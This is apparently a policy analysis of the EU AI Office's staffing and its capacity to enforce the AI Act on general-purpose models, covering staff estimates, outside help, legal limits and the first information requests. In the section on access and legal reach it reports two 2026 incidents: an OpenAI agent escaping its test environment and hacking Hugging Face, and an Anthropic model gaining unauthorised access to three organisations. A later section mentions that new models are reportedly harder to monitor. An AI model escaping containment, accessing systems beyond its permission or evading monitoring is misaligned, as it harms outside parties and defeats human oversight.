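The calculation may be too pessimistic, because many new releases are small updates or cheaper versions of an existing model, and the Office could focus on each company's most capable one. With ten such models a year, 21 specialists could spend about two person-years on each, which looks much more manageable. Whether the Office has enough staff therefore depends as much on which models it chooses to examine as on how many people it employs.

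### Pour Demain's recommendation of 160 staff

The best-known estimate of what the Office needs comes from the think tank Pour Demain. In a report published by May 2026, it concluded that the planned staff and budget looked inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. It recommended that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Lawfare does not give the calculation behind this recommendation. Other figures help show what would have to be true for 160 to be about right.

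The closest comparison inside the Commission is the DSA. In 2025, about 138 full-time equivalents worked on the fee-funded supervision of 24 platforms and search engines, or about 5.75 per service. At the same rate, 30 model providers would require about 173 full-time equivalents, slightly more than Pour Demain recommends, and ten would require about 58.

On this comparison, 160 people is reasonable if most of the 30 or more providers need as much attention as a large online platform. That seems unlikely, since a company with a modest model mainly has to keep its documents in order and respect copyright. But a model with systemic risk may well need more people than a platform, because the Office may have to run difficult experiments on it as well as study the company's records. If ten providers of such models needed 12 people each and 20 others needed two each, the Office would need 160 people.

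AISI, the British institute, had about 90 technical staff by August 2025. If half of Pour Demain's 160 were technical specialists, the EU would have 80, still fewer than AISI had five years earlier. In the table's middle case, those 80 would have about 117 weeks for each model instead of 31. AISI also started with more money, £100 million against €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to Centre for Future Generations figures quoted by Transformer. These were initial sums rather than yearly budgets, so they show the difference in ambition better than the difference in present spending.

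A staff of 160 would be a little more than double the 71 people in the safety and regulation units, and four times the number in the safety unit alone.

If the two units reach 111 people by the end of 2027, they will need another 49 over three years, or about 16 a year, to reach 160 by the end of 2030. That pace is realistic, since the whole Office grew by about 15 people between autumn 2025 and June 2026. However, the first technology specialists, recruited through the 2024 calls, will reach the six-year limit on their contracts around 2030 or 2031, so the Office will have to replace some of its most experienced people while it is still trying to grow.

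Employing 160 staff on the same mix of contracts as in the earlier cost estimate would cost about €24 million a year, €13 million more than the current 71 cost. The EU could afford that if its budget limits on staff allow it.

Any staffing target for 2030 is also uncertain because the work will change. AI agents may take over much of the routine testing, which would let each specialist cover more models. But more companies may also be able to build very capable models by then, which would increase the need for staff.

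### Mythos and the doubts about capacity

The debate became more urgent in the first half of 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyberattack capabilities. The model prompted Piotr Müller to ask a parliamentary question about the Office's staff and technical capacity.

In her reply, Virkkunen described the safety unit's technical staff and their strength in cybersecurity. She also said that from August companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models, according to Pisonero Hernández. Anthropic had already offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos.

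Her reply was reassuring about expertise, since Mythos called for cybersecurity skills. But it did not settle whether the EU had the capacity to enforce its rules, because the number of people with technical backgrounds does not show which tests they can run or how quickly they can assess a new model. The episode also showed how much the EU depended on goodwill before August. ENISA's chance to examine the model came from an offer that Anthropic did not have to make.

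In European Business Review in December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already raised doubts, pointing to delays. According to the article, only a small team was working on the code of practice, and people had waited months for the training data summary template. The Commission had also opened its consultation on the banned uses of AI just three months before the bans took effect.

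The AI Act's Advisory Forum, through which companies and civil society advise the Commission, was also late. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, the signatories of an appeal called its absence a missed opportunity to test the omnibus rigorously. The Forum first met only in mid-2026, when the omnibus was nearly finished.

A shortage of staff could explain these delays, but a consultation can also start late because officials disagree about the text or because governments and companies are lobbying against it.

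In autumn 2025 Transformer suggested that even 160 people might be too few for the whole Office, let alone for supervising models. Joel Christoph, who wrote the Lawfare article, considers the Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate". He adds that even fewer independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most capable models. If he is right, hiring more contractors will not solve the problem, because the contractors would recruit from the same small group.

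### How much help can the Office get from others?

The Office's staff count understates its capacity, mainly because the AI Act makes AI companies do most of the testing. A provider of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft, and track and report serious incidents. The Office then checks the work, much as a tax authority checks the returns that taxpayers file.

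This arrangement is the strongest argument that a fairly small team could be enough. The companies have more specialists and computing power than any regulator, and they know their own models best. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice and are following it.

But the AI Office also needs people who can check what companies report. In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, the signatories argue that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies report about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about test results or computing power used.

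Some evidence supports their view. All providers must publish a summary of their training data, but Euractiv reports that many had supplied only sketchy information or none. An evaluation that looks complete but leaves out the most worrying test is much harder to spot than a missing summary, and only a specialist with time to look closely is likely to find it.

The other sources of help are useful but limited:

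- Contractors can build and run tests for the Office, but their contracts cost only about as much as 24 of the Commission's own contract agents.
- The scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a serious risk, which can lead to an evaluation. The Office can also appoint panel members to carry out evaluations. If each gave a hypothetical ten days a year, the panel would supply 600 working days, about as many as three full-time employees.
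- ENISA has expertise in cyberattacks, but this is only one of the risks the Office has to assess.
- The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, employs many researchers. The Commission does not seem to have published how many of them work on supervising AI models.
- Complaints from the public, whistleblowers at AI companies and businesses that build on the models can reveal problems that no test would find. The Office has opened a separate channel for each group, and somebody has to read what comes in.

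National authorities can do less because they have no direct responsibility for general-purpose models and many are short of staff themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute, Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical experts to better-paid jobs at technology companies. He also thought richer governments might hesitate to act against AI companies they were investing in. The omnibus moves many systems to the Office, so supervision depends less on these authorities and more on the Office's own staff.

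### Access and legal reach

Even with a much larger budget, the Office would find it hard to get some of what it needs quickly. Specialists are hard to recruit because of the Commission's pay scales, slow procedures and citizenship rule. The Office now has a legal right to access models, but it also needs technical arrangements with each company. A regulator learns more by switching off a model's safety filters or observing the model in the company's own test environment than by only typing questions into a chatbot.

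The AI Office may also have to defend its powers in court. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers already disagree about whether the AI Act covers two incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

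The Act may not cover tests before release, because its obligations apply to models on the EU market and a company may test a version it has not released there. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not comment on which versions were available in the EU. If a court decided that the Act did not cover these tests, hiring more people would not help the Office investigate them.

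The legal uncertainty also affects what staff the Office needs. It needs lawyers for cases that depend on the meaning of "placed on the market", and engineers to judge whether an agent is likely to escape again.

### What the Office did in its first four months of enforcement

In the week of 24 August 2026, Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv that the first formal requests for information had been sent. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* also reports that they went to more than 30 providers.

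Most of the companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety:

- how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing the model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen said not every provider had received the safety questions, because the Office had already been in close contact with some of them. She did not name the recipients.

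Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose company represents model providers, found the requests more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. He wrote in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Office "has done its homework". His praise is fairly good evidence that the Office can handle the first stage of enforcement competently, because he works on the companies' side.

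The Commission took a harder tone in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for the companies to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen.

On 14 October Euronews reported that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the two summer incidents, after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Virkkunen confirming at a summit in Dublin that the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Those are the same subjects as in August, so she may have meant the first requests rather than a second round.

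In a new follow-up in November, the Office asked the two companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response, a Commission spokesperson said. According to Uuk, the Commission also wanted to know about reports that the newest models were becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, each model will need more specialist time.

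By early December the Commission does not seem to have announced any formal model evaluation, order to change a model, or fine. Four months is too short to blame this on a lack of staff. The Commission opened its first DSA proceedings within months of the rules taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, even though the DSA team was larger and had experience from competition cases.

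The AI Office has neither issued a fine nor announced an evaluation of a model, and the lack of an announced evaluation reveals more about its technical capacity. The Office can test a model itself when a company's information is insufficient, and by October it had reportedly found the voluntary documents from two companies insufficient. It may have good reasons to wait for fuller answers, or it may be testing a model without saying so. The first evaluation it makes public will be a better test of its capacity than more requests for information, because a small team of lawyers and policy staff can send those to 30 companies at once.
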